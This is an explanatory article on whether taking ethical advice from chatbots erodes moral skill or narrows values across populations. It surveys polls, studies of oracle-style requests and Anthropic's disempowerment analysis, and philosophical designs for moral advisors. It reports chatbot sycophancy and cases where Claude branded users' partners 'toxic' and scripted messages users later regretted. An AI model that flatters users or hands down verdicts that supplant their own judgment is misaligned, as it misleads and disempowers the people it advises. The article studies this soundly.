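# Moral deskilling and value homogenization when people take ethical advice from AI

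## What AI moral advice is and how often people seek it

AI moral advice is guidance on a moral question that a person gets from an artificial intelligence system, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The questions can be ordinary, such as whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding, how much a grown child owes an ageing parent, or whether to report a colleague who pads expenses. Some philosophers hold that well-designed advice could make its users morally better. Others fear that people who rely on it will lose some of their moral judgment, or that millions of users who consult the same few systems will gradually adopt the same few values.

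These chatbots run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. A developer first trains the model on a vast amount of text and then adjusts it so that its replies suit the people who use it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which people compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses those predictions as a reward in further training. Developers now often add examples generated from written principles. The moral outlook of a reply therefore comes from the original text, the raters' tastes and the developer's principles, all of which are in place before the user types anything. People's ratings mostly capture what pleases them at the moment, and they can encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

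An AI advisor is any AI system that someone consults on a moral question. After a quarrel over money, for example, a flatmate might ask a chatbot who was in the right, ask what to do now, or ask it to write an apology. Writing the apology counts as moral advice because the writer has to decide what to admit, what to leave out and whether to offer anything in return. Correcting the spelling in an apology the flatmate has already written does not count.

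### Moral skill and the two risks

Moral skill is the learned ability to notice what matters morally, reason about it, reach a judgment and act on it. Suppose a team leader is in a meeting where a colleague presents a trainee's idea as his own. She notices that the trainee has gone quiet, and why. She reasons that the trainee deserves the credit, but that the colleague may have made an honest mistake and a public correction would humiliate him. She judges that she ought to raise it with the colleague privately that afternoon. Then she has to act, by going to his office and working out what to say.

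A chatbot can take over some of this work more easily than the rest. Reasoning and judging can go to it whole, and so can the wording of whatever she says at the door. Noticing mostly cannot, because the chatbot has only what the user types, and a team leader who missed the trainee's silence would never have opened the conversation. (An advisor may still point out something in her account that she had passed over.)

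Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as using a shopping list to remember what to buy or asking a chatbot who is right in a quarrel over money. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill, or the failure to acquire it, through lack of practice. It may follow if a person offloads moral questions often enough, and a teenager who has always asked a chatbot may never have developed the skill. Value homogenization is a fall in the variety of moral views or priorities across a population.

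Moral deskilling and value homogenization can each occur without the other. Deskilling could occur alone in a town where everyone has an AI advisor set to their own creed, so that Catholics get Catholic answers and utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on well-being, get utilitarian ones. After ten years the residents would disagree as widely as ever, but they would be at a loss when the service went down for a week, because none of them had worked through a hard case unaided in all that time. The reverse could happen in a debating club whose members argue every case at length with the same chatbot, which reliably brings up personal autonomy and seldom brings up loyalty. The members would get quicker at spotting objections and better at defending a view, but they would also all come to rank autonomy above loyalty. Researchers therefore have to see how people manage without the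 advisor to detect deskilling, and compare many people's views over time to detect homogenization.

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count deskilling as disempowering only when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. Moral skill seems to be the clearest example, though supporters of AI advice may reply that a good advisor would improve how its users see and judge.

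### What the polls show

Pew Research Center polling found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Only about one in ten US adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew figures that the religion scholar Morgan Shipley cites in Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026).

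British figures are higher and depend heavily on the question. In July 2025 Ipsos (2025) asked 2,189 online adults aged 16 to 75 what they had ever used AI tools for. Advice about personal problems or issues was chosen by 18%, and advice about romance by 7%. In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults by the research firm Opinium. In that poll, 21% of all respondents and 42% of Generation Z adults said they use chatbots for personal guidance. Among people who use them this way, 54% found the AI more helpful than family and friends and another 30% found the two equally helpful, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

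Opinium had surveyed another 2,000 UK adults three months earlier, for the price-comparison service Uswitch, and found a figure of 43%. The two results need not conflict, because the higher figure covers anyone who has asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, while the lower one concerns personal and relationship matters. The most frequent subjects in the Uswitch survey were health, money and career, as Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports, and a question about a mortgage could count towards only the higher figure. Uswitch, which published the results as *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), also had an interest in a striking headline. Still, some of its findings bear on deskilling. Among UK adults, 18% had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, and among Generation Z the share was 40%. However, 21% of users said they had opened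 up more to friends and family since turning to AI, compared with 16% who said they had done so less.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Large language models in the UK* found that 31% of regular British users of language models use them for personal and emotional support, which includes talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. It also found that 38% of respondents trusted the models for advice on personal relationships.

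Not every personal question is a moral one, so these polls give at best a rough upper limit on the number of people who seek moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) asked about morality directly. It surveyed 695 US adults in two rounds, in March and September 2025, and had them rate how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more". More religious people tended to seek it more often, even though church leaders, including Pope Leo XIV, have warned against treating AI as an oracle. The correlation between seeking AI moral advice and religious practice (prayer and attendance at services) was 0.31 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. With self-described religiosity, it was 0.21 and 0.27. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income,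 social status and politics. It is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 leaves about nine tenths of the variation between people unexplained.

A general habit of seeking advice best explained the link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice. Religious respondents sought moral advice more often from 13 other non-religious sources, and this habit, when tested on its own, accounted for 81% of the link in the first round and 66% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters accounted for a smaller part. Zheng and colleagues conclude that believers use AI alongside their other advisers, not in place of them. Their data come from paid online volunteers at one point in time, so they cannot show that religious practice causes people to ask AI. They also left "Yourself" out of the average of other sources, which is reasonable because private reflection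 is not outside guidance. The result therefore bears on whether AI displaces clergy and friends, but leaves open whether it displaces a person's own thinking, which is what matters for deskilling.

### Asking for a ruling

Polls depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the messages people send to AI. It defines oracle use as asking an AI for an interpretation, judgment, decision or script, rather than for material from which to make one's own. The name refers to oracles such as the one at Delphi. The paper argues that a Greek oracle's ambiguous answer still had to be interpreted, and that much of the benefit came from framing the question and noticing one's own reaction to the reply. A chatbot's answer is specific and confident, so it leaves the user much less to do.

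The researchers sorted personal questions into four tasks and gave each task two roles. In one role the user treats the AI as an oracle, and in the other users make the judgment themselves. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: tells the user whether a text message means that a friend is upset | Contextualizer: lists several ways to read the message |
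| Normative judgment | Evaluator: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what might make such criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: picks one course for the user | Strategist: maps the options and their likely consequences |
| Acting, in writing | Ghost-writer: works out what to say and writes it | Editor: revises a draft whose substance the user supplied |

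The tasks correspond only loosely to the parts of moral skill, but the comparison is still useful. A user who asks the AI to act as an Evaluator delegates both reasoning and judging, while a user who wants a Ghost-writer may have already made the judgment and want the AI to carry out part of the action.

The team used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label messages in bulk and checked its labels against those of two human experts on 219 examples. The experts agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was substantial but far from perfect. The team left out messages in which a user only described a situation or a feeling, even if the user was hoping for advice.

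They first applied the labels to two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024, and they kept 60,376 English-language prompts with some personal or subjective element. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, has 8,526 prompts from 1,058 users. Even in the filtered WildChat set, only 18% of prompts were personal questions that fitted one of the eight roles, compared with 38% in ThoughtTrace. Among these questions, when people wanted to understand someone or to know whether something was right, more than 90% of their requests were oracle requests. The share was about 45% when they were choosing what to do and a little over half for writing.

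The 90% figure shows that people with a question about right and wrong hardly ever ask a chatbot for the considerations on each side. It does not show whether they accept the answer. "Was I unreasonable?" is an ordinary way to ask, and someone who asks it may go on to argue with the answer or ignore it. Cheng and colleagues state that they captured how people pose questions, not what they do with the replies.

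Public collections over-represent enthusiasts, so the team also asked people to donate their own chat histories. Of 932 people who started the survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, 139 qualified and 52 finished. They donated 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The proportion of oracle requests rose steadily. Its correlation with time, counted in three-month periods, was 0.80, which measures how regular the rise was, not how large. Requests for an Interpreter and for a Decision-maker both increased significantly, while requests for a Strategist fell. In WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator roles grew as a share of personal questions, but only the growth in Interpreter requests remained statistically significant when measured against all prompts. The evidence for a rise is therefore firmer for Interpreter requests ("what did she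 mean by that?") than for Evaluator requests ("was I wrong?"). The researchers cannot fully separate changes in users' behavior from changes in the chatbots or in who was using them.

Before they saw any analysis, the 52 donors ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent one, while random choice among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second and Decision-maker fourth, but in the data Decision-maker came first and Deliberator second from last. People believed they were asking for help in thinking when they were mostly asking for answers. This casts some doubt on surveys about how people use AI advice, including those above. It also makes the habit harder to correct, since a user who thinks she is deliberating has no reason to change.

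When the researchers showed donors the results, 51 of the 52 accepted them as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote of feeling "a little gross". Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it more than they would like. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and six leaned towards being told what to do.

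People may ask everyone for rulings, with AI as just one more source. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 520 US participants. Each chose a real decision they were unsure about, in their relationships or work, and discussed it over six to eight turns. Some knew they were talking to an AI (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The rest believed their partner was another participant, but it was one of the same three models, instructed to play a human and with artificial delays before its messages.

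Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to a declared AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. About 65% of participants sent the AI at least one such request, and 51% sent one to the supposed human. Most of the gap came from requests for a decision. Within the AI group, participants who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to make oracle requests. The researchers acknowledge that a model playing a human also writes differently, so participants may have responded to its style as well as to their belief about who was there. The team's other tests, which changed the model's behaviour, indicate that a chatbot's manner does affect how often people treat it as an oracle.

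The samples limit how far these findings generalize. The 52 donors were Americans who already used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations, and WildChat over-represents heavy users. The study also doesn't measure moral advice separately from other personal questions, which include fitness goals, plans for the evening and emails asking a professor for an extension. Only the Evaluator role comes close to giving a moral verdict, and it also covers predictions about the future.

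### Handing over moral judgment

Sharma and colleagues, a team from academic groups and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used software that produces summaries so that no researcher reads an individual's chat. They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that conflict with their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, they measured the potential for each of these outcomes. Moral judgment falls under a category called distorted value judgment, and the potential for it arises when users delegate moral judgments and their understanding of values to the AI. This potential is mild if the user occasionally asks for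 the AI's opinion on values, moderate if the AI becomes an arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically outsources moral judgment.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a research summary published in January 2026, reports severe cases in roughly one conversation in 2,100, moderate cases in about one in 210, and mild cases in about one in 70. Together, these make up about one conversation in 50. The summary considers a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, there would be nearly 50,000 severe cases daily.

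The one-in-50 figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% in the oracle study because the two have different denominators. Cheng and colleagues counted single messages within a pool of personal questions. The Claude figures cover every kind of conversation, and about 40% of those concerned software development, where the risk was close to nil. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds according to the paper, and about 9.5% did according to a chart on Anthropic's page.

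In the summaries, almost all the users in the moderate and severe groups asked for a verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and few pushed back on the answer. The most common subject was the character of someone in the user's life. Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in some conversations it divided the blame in a dispute by percentages. Some users had Claude script their messages to partners and relatives, and some of these users sent the messages and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgment in the main sample, though their method could detect one only if the user came to regret a judgment and told Claude so in the same conversation.

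Several choices in the study affect what can be concluded from these rates. Another version of Claude did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it treats "mild" and "moderate" as a match. The scale also assumes that each person must discover their own values. A chatbot can therefore be rated a risk for correctly telling a frightened woman that her partner's conduct is abusive, but not for only helping her clarify her values. Someone who thinks there are moral truths worth telling people would draw the scale differently. The study also does not measure skill. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a user in a given situation, so a person can be disempowered without losing any ability.

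The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the transcript showed signs, often the user's own expression of regret, that the user's judgments or actions had in fact gone against their values.

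## The case that AI advice can make people morally better

Philosophers who favour AI moral advice usually begin with how often people fail to meet standards they already accept. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, give the example of someone who cares about the environment and has an empty cup to throw away. She often picks the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go, and she has no time to find out.

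People fall short in other ways too. Fearing an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. Racial bias distorts some of the judgments even committed egalitarians make. People who judge well may still act badly because of weak will or low blood sugar, which one study linked to aggression between spouses. Giubilini and Savulescu conclude that a device that supplied the missing facts and held people to their own principles could make them behave better without dictating their values.

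### An advisor modelled on the ideal observer

The design comes from a theory about what moral words mean. In the early 1950s the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that when people call an act wrong, they mean that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It has no passions, judges consistently, and favours no person or thing merely for being that particular one. It is otherwise a normal human being.

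In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) state a version of ideal observer theory that concerns justification. In this version, people are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. The theory doesn't specify whether they would care about consequences, rules or something else, so people who disagree about this can all accept it.

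Critics objected that no human fits Firth's description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could come closer to it than people can. Their proposed artificial moral advisor would derive advice from the user's own moral criteria. It would be as dispassionate as Firth's observer, and as disinterested unless the user told it to favour someone. It would also be consistent, always producing the same answer from the same criteria, facts and request.

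The advisor would not be omniscient. It would have to choose which facts to collect, and it would do so using the user's values. For example, it would look up menus for a vegetarian and wages for a trade unionist. Firth could not have allowed this selection, because he was trying to define morality, and a test of which facts are morally relevant would have presupposed a definition. The software would not be a normal human being either, although Giubilini and Savulescu think that the user and the advisor together would be normal in every respect that the user had not delegated.

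The artificial moral advisor's largest departure from Firth's observer is in whose standpoint its advice expresses. The advisor gives conditional verdicts of the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", whereas the observer's verdicts hold for everyone.

Users could state their principles outright, or the system could ask what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. Users could also choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires. In an earlier proposal by Savulescu and Maslen (2015), users picked values from a list and ranked them. Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts set some limits. For example, the advisor might refuse to recommend killing or stealing, even though either could be right on rare occasions.

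They believe this arrangement respects autonomy because the values come from the user, who can also reject the advice. They also say it enhances autonomy by helping people live by their own moral outlook. The advisor might change that outlook as well. Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Narrow reflective equilibrium involves adjustment within one moral outlook, while wide reflective equilibrium also involves weighing that outlook against its rivals.

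Surprising advice could lead someone to change either her behavior or her moral view. Suppose an AI advisor tells a utilitarian to give half of her income to charity. She might decide that she has been too comfortable and give a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another view. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore consider it a strength that the advisor would sometimes give answers its users dislike.

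### The daughter's case

Suppose a father learns he has advanced cancer. He tells his daughter, but asks her to hide the diagnosis from her brother, who has just started a job abroad after a long depression. The brother plans to visit at Christmas, four months away, and the doctors doubt the father will live that long. The brother will phone his sister on Sunday, as he does every week.

Giubilini and Savulescu describe an advisor that takes in information, models it according to the user's criteria, performs a task and gives an output. The daughter's advisor would start by asking about her values. From her answers about other situations, it might work out that she cares about her father's control over his own medical news, about not deceiving her brother, and about whether her brother gets to see their father in time. It would then look up typical survival at this stage of the disease, the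 price of an earlier flight, and research on bad news and relapse after depression.

Next it would compare her options. Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula for this, but the simplest would be a weighted sum. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The advisor multiplies each score by the weight the daughter gives that criterion, then adds up the results for each option. The numbers below are invented.

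| Option | Father's control (score) | Not deceiving (score) | Seeing him in time (score) | Total, weights 4, 3, 3 | Total, weights 6, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret, and lie if her brother asks | 10 | 0 | 1 | 43 | 62 |
| Volunteer nothing, but don't lie if he asks | 8 | 5 | 3 | 56 | 64 |
| Give her father a week to tell him, then do it herself | 4 | 8 | 9 | 67 | 58 |
| Tell him on Sunday | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

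With weights of 4, 3 and 3, the advisor would recommend giving her father a week and rank the other options below it. This could take seconds. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that close friends and relatives might share their advisors' data, so her advisor could also use her brother's settings, which might show that he would want to hear about any serious illness in the family. If sensors showed that she was exhausted, the advisor might suggest waiting until morning.

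She may recoil from overriding a dying man's wish. She could then conclude that her father's control matters more to her than her earlier answers implied, and raise its weight. Or she could keep the weights and soften the advice by giving him two weeks. Both would be moves towards narrow reflective equilibrium. If she began to doubt that a dying parent's request should be weighed against other goods at all, she would be comparing moral outlooks, which is part of seeking wide reflective equilibrium.

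### The Socratic assistant

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that this advisor leaves the user too little to do. Once the daughter has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She doesn't need to understand how it follows from what she entered, so if the system went down, she would decide no better than before. Lara also doubts that the daughter would revise her values, because people are already reluctant to do so and would be more reluctant if a seemingly reliable computer had based its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen had already acknowledged that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

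This objection rests on a different idea of moral improvement. For Lara, people improve morally when they become more autonomous, meaning they have thought about their values, identify with them, and have the self-control to act on them. A Socratic assistant would aim to increase users' autonomy by questioning their reasoning and leaving the verdict to them. Lara's version, SocrAI, expands a design that Lara and the philosopher Jan Deckers published in 2020. It borrows from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps other people give birth to their own ideas.

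SocrAI asks the user for a provisional answer before anything else. The daughter might say that she will keep the secret, because it is her father's illness and therefore his news to give. The assistant would then test this answer in several ways:

- **Evidence.** It asks what makes her think that the news would cause a relapse. She may realise that she has only her father's fear to go on.
- **Concepts.** It asks what she counts as lying, and whether changing the subject on Sunday would qualify.
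- **Logic.** It asks whether she would have accepted the same reasoning if her father had told her brother and kept the news from her.
- **Ethical debate.** It explains how the main moral theories treat confidences, so that she knows which objections her view has to meet.
- **Perspective.** It asks her to imagine how her brother would think and feel if he found out after the funeral. Lara suggests using virtual reality for this, and wants users to understand the other person's experience without the assistant steering them towards pity.

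At each step SocrAI assesses whether her answer meets the relevant standard and uses that assessment to choose the next question. It never adds up a total or ranks her options. She ends with her own judgment and the reasons for it, and that judgment may be the one she started with. SocrAI could then advise her on carrying it out, for example on how to tell her father that she won't lie if her brother asks.

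Lara calls the assistant neutral because its standards concern how people reason, not what they conclude. One objection is that it would only train people to argue well for whatever they already believe. Lara replies that requiring consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts would rule out many widely held moral positions. Several incompatible views would still meet these standards, which Lara welcomes because people choose more freely when they can see a range of defensible options.

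The assistant would not be fully neutral, because Lara holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Many traditions hold that a parent's claims come before a sibling's. An assistant built to Lara's standard would put more pressure on a daughter who believes this than on one who treats all her relatives alike.

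Lara argues that a machine has advantages over a philosophically trained teacher who could ask the same questions. It can process far more information, never tires, and is available at any hour in many languages. A teacher's feelings about the pupil and the topic can also influence the questions. Users may find the machine's observations more reliable, particularly if they can stop at any time and ask where a claim came from. Lara conceded in 2021 that human teachers were much more agile in conversation, but chatbots have since closed most of that gap, which strengthens the case for using a machine.

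Lara wanted an assistant with no human or animal form and no imitation of the user's emotions, to protect the user's independence. Popular chatbots, by contrast, are warm and personable, and can be sycophantic, so Lara's argument supports a colder product than the ones most people use. Lara also admits that the questioning will sometimes be unpleasant, and that only people who already see some value in an examined life are likely to keep it up. The daughter, who has a phone call due on Sunday, may just want an answer.

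### Objections from moral psychology

In the daughter's table, moving two points of weight to her father's control changed the recommendation. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people's priorities constantly shift like this, so nobody has a stable set of values to enter. The daughter might change the weights after a tearful conversation with her father, then change them back after a cheerful message from her brother.

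Liu and colleagues trace this to how the brain assigns value. One system attaches learned values directly to actions, so that lying to a brother feels bad. Another estimates each action's consequences, such as a brother arriving too late. The balance between the two depends on experience, incentives, time and the difficulty of the task, so a person is never free of all bias when entering their "true" values. Liu and colleagues add that this flexibility is useful because people face situations that no earlier list of priorities anticipated.

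Supporters of the advisor can reply that some of these shifts are errors by the person's own standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that most people agree that ignorance, inattention, confusion and bias should not settle moral questions, and readily criticise others on these grounds. If the daughter's weights changed because she had slept only three hours, she would probably discount the change. But if they changed because her brother had asked her directly whether their father was ill, she would have responded to a reason. An advisor that showed her how the ranking depends on the weights could help her notice the shift, but she would still have to decide whether it was an error or a response to a reason.

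The fixed limits also cause problems. A rule against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses, and a rule against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu think such exceptions are too rare to matter much. Liu and colleagues reply that values conflict every day and that a general-purpose advisor would need a way to handle every combination.

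Liu and colleagues also point out that deciding whether to take advice is itself a moral judgment, so it is open to the same biases the advisor is meant to correct. People tend to accept information that suits their views and attack information that doesn't. If the daughter already wants to keep the secret, she may trust the advisor when it agrees and blame the software when it doesn't. A system that learned from her reactions would gradually start recommending what she wanted to hear. They published this a few months before ChatGPT's public release, and the sycophancy of later chatbots is close to what they predicted.

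Liu and colleagues take another argument from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he takes the question to a priest, he already has some idea of what the priest will say, so in choosing an advisor he has partly chosen the answer. The same applies to a daughter who picks the Catholic version of the advisor over the utilitarian one. Liu and colleagues combine this with an ancient puzzle. To tell good advice from bad, she must already know what good advice looks like, and then she hardly needs it.

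People often recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves, as when they are told the solution to a crossword clue. Much of what an advisor offers is also factual. For example, a daughter may know that her brother should have the chance to say goodbye to a dying relative without realising that Christmas is probably too late.

Finally, Liu and colleagues distinguish between helping people act better than they otherwise would and improving their motives or character. They doubt that the artificial moral advisor would do much of either, since it gives people no incentive to follow its advice, and they suspect that a Socratic assistant would be better at improving motives or character. They see more promise for the advisor in medicine, where clinicians share a framework of four principles (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) and hospitals hold large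 amounts of data. Even there, they report problems with IBM's Watson, a system that advised doctors and that Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as an example of what the technology could do. Watson gave some unsafe and incorrect recommendations for cancer treatment, and it could not allow for what individual patients valued because its only criterion was disease-free survival.

### A model trained on the user's own record

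Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted much of the complaint about shifting values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with three co-authors, criticises earlier proposals, including their own, for assuming that a person's morality doesn't change. It also questions whether people can discover their values just by looking inward. People often have to infer what they care about from what they have done, and a friend may see the pattern first.

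Their new proposal, iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), is a language model further trained on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, transcripts of conversations and records of behaviour. When the user asks for insight or advice, it would describe what kind of person makes the choices the user has made, which values such a person puts first, and what that person would probably do now. It would also give reasons and a confidence level for its answer.

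In one example, Alex cares deeply about family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. The AI adviser iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between visits to her parents are growing, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also shows her that, over the past year, she has come to prioritize career and success over family and loyalty. Alex can then decide whether she wants to be that kind of person.

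In the diagnosis case, iSAGE would ask the daughter for access to her records and would need to question her less about her values. It might find an old message in which she was furious with her cousins for concealing an aunt's illness. From this and similar evidence, it would estimate that she ranks candour above family peace and report that someone with her history would probably tell her brother. She might have forgotten the message, and Giubilini and colleagues note that people tend to remember their past choices favourably.

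But the daughter needs advice about what she should do, and a model that predicts her behaviour may only repeat her habits. If she has avoided every difficult conversation of her adult life, an accurate model will predict that she avoids this one. Giubilini and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that iSAGE point out conflicts between users' conduct and the values they profess. It could also consult a model of someone the user admires, such as a favourite philosopher. But when the daughter's conduct and values conflict, she cannot tell from the record which ought to change. To decide, she needs moral reasoning of the kind the earlier proposals tried to supply.

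Giubilini and colleagues describe their contribution as theoretical. They cite evidence that language models can infer people's preferences, including a study in which a model's high-confidence predictions from user profiles were more than 80% accurate, but none of this research tested personalized moral guidance. They also acknowledge that the training data would be very private, though storing the model on the user's own device would help protect them. They warn that an unflattering portrait might discourage people. For example, an environmentalist who learns how far she has fallen short might give up on the cause. Predicting someone's character could also help make the prediction true.

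### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare these proposals by asking how people learn from them. They begin with two friends deciding whether to go for a walk, one of whom notices that it is raining. He can tell his friend, who then takes his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain herself. She ends up with the same belief either way, but her knowledge depends on his reliability in the first case and on her own eyes in the second.

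An authority machine gives advice that users are meant to take at face value. An inspiration machine gives them something to think through so that they reach their own view. Moral deference means holding a moral view because someone or something else holds it, without grasping the reasons. Landes and colleagues favour inspiration machines because they think such deference leaves people poorly prepared for new cases. They add that everyone owes the community their own moral thinking, and that virtue takes practice. They also share the worry about deskilling that the philosopher Shannon Vallor, one of Liu's co-authors, raised in 2015.

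They classify the artificial moral advisor as an authority machine, and the Socratic assistant and iSAGE as inspiration machines. But they also say that what matters is how the user treats the output. The daughter could easily hear the question "Are you sure you want to lie to him?" as an instruction, while a flat statement that she ought to tell her brother could start her thinking if she took it as a claim to argue with.

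This weakens the case against the artificial moral advisor. Landes and colleagues object mainly to recommendations that come without reasons, and Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal doesn't require the advisor to hide its reasons. A ranked list that showed the scores would give the daughter plenty to dispute. However, many users would probably look only at the top option. Cheng and colleagues found that people who consult a chatbot about right and wrong nearly always ask for a verdict. Such users may treat any machine that gives one as an authority. The Socratic assistant has an advantage here because it gives no verdict to defer to.

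A Socratic assistant also has its own problem, which Landes and colleagues call legitimacy. They imagine a researcher whose colleague jokes, every time they meet, that she has got her statistics wrong. She laughs and does nothing, but when a trained statistician asks whether she ran the right tests, she goes back and checks. Users must respect the assistant enough, as she respects the statistician, for its questions to seem worth the effort. If they respect it too much, though, they will start looking for the answer its questions seem to point to.

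Much of the disagreement is about what "morally better" means. Landes and colleagues count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives, so they would exclude an app that steers an environmentalist to the right bin. Lara would exclude it too, because it leaves the environmentalist no better able to decide for herself. Giubilini and Savulescu would count it, because she now acts as she thinks she should. Their standard makes good sense from the brother's point of view. If the advisor's facts about survival bring him home in October, he gets to see his father, whatever the effect on his sister's character. The stricter standards matter more for her next decision, which she may have to make without help.

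### Whether the advice is any good

All of these benefits depend on the quality of the system's responses. A Socratic assistant that misses the weak point in an argument wastes the user's effort, and an advisor that gets the facts wrong can do harm. Quality is hard to measure because moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so many researchers have asked people what they think of the advice.

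The best-known comparison of AI and human moral advice is by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In another comparison, participants preferred moral explanations from an older GPT model to those of a representative sample of Americans.

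GPT-4o is several generations old, so current models may well do better on this measure. But the study measured perceived expertise, and fluent prose and a sympathetic tone can raise a rating without making the advice wiser. Participants were also judging advice to strangers, which they would not have to act on themselves. Ratings from people who do have something at stake are not obviously more reliable, since Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received an above-average share of thumbs up.

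Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer a way to think about soundness without agreeing on a moral theory. They describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. He was groggy, could not review the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose using surveys and experiments to find out which features of patients people consider morally relevant, then using machine learning to predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. They aim to correct mistakes that people would recognise as mistakes.

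Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg find a precedent in the opinions of US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The two cite later research as confirming this. Researchers could test moral advice in a similar way by showing people a chatbot's answer to the daughter, then giving them the survival figures and the brother's side of the story, and seeing whether they still endorsed the answer. Advice that people still endorsed would have a better claim to be sound than advice they only liked on first reading. This test would not satisfy someone who thinks that well-informed and impartial people can still be wrong about morality, but it would catch many ordinary errors.

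Another approach is to examine models' reasoning directly. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that earlier tests focused too much on models' final verdicts. They used the philosophical proposals for moral assistants to decide what such a system should be able to do, then built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for openly available language models. It covers deductive moral reasoning, which applies given principles to a case, and abductive moral reasoning, which works back from a case to the considerations that would best explain a judgment about it. Performance varied considerably between models, and their most persistent shortcomings were in abductive reasoning.

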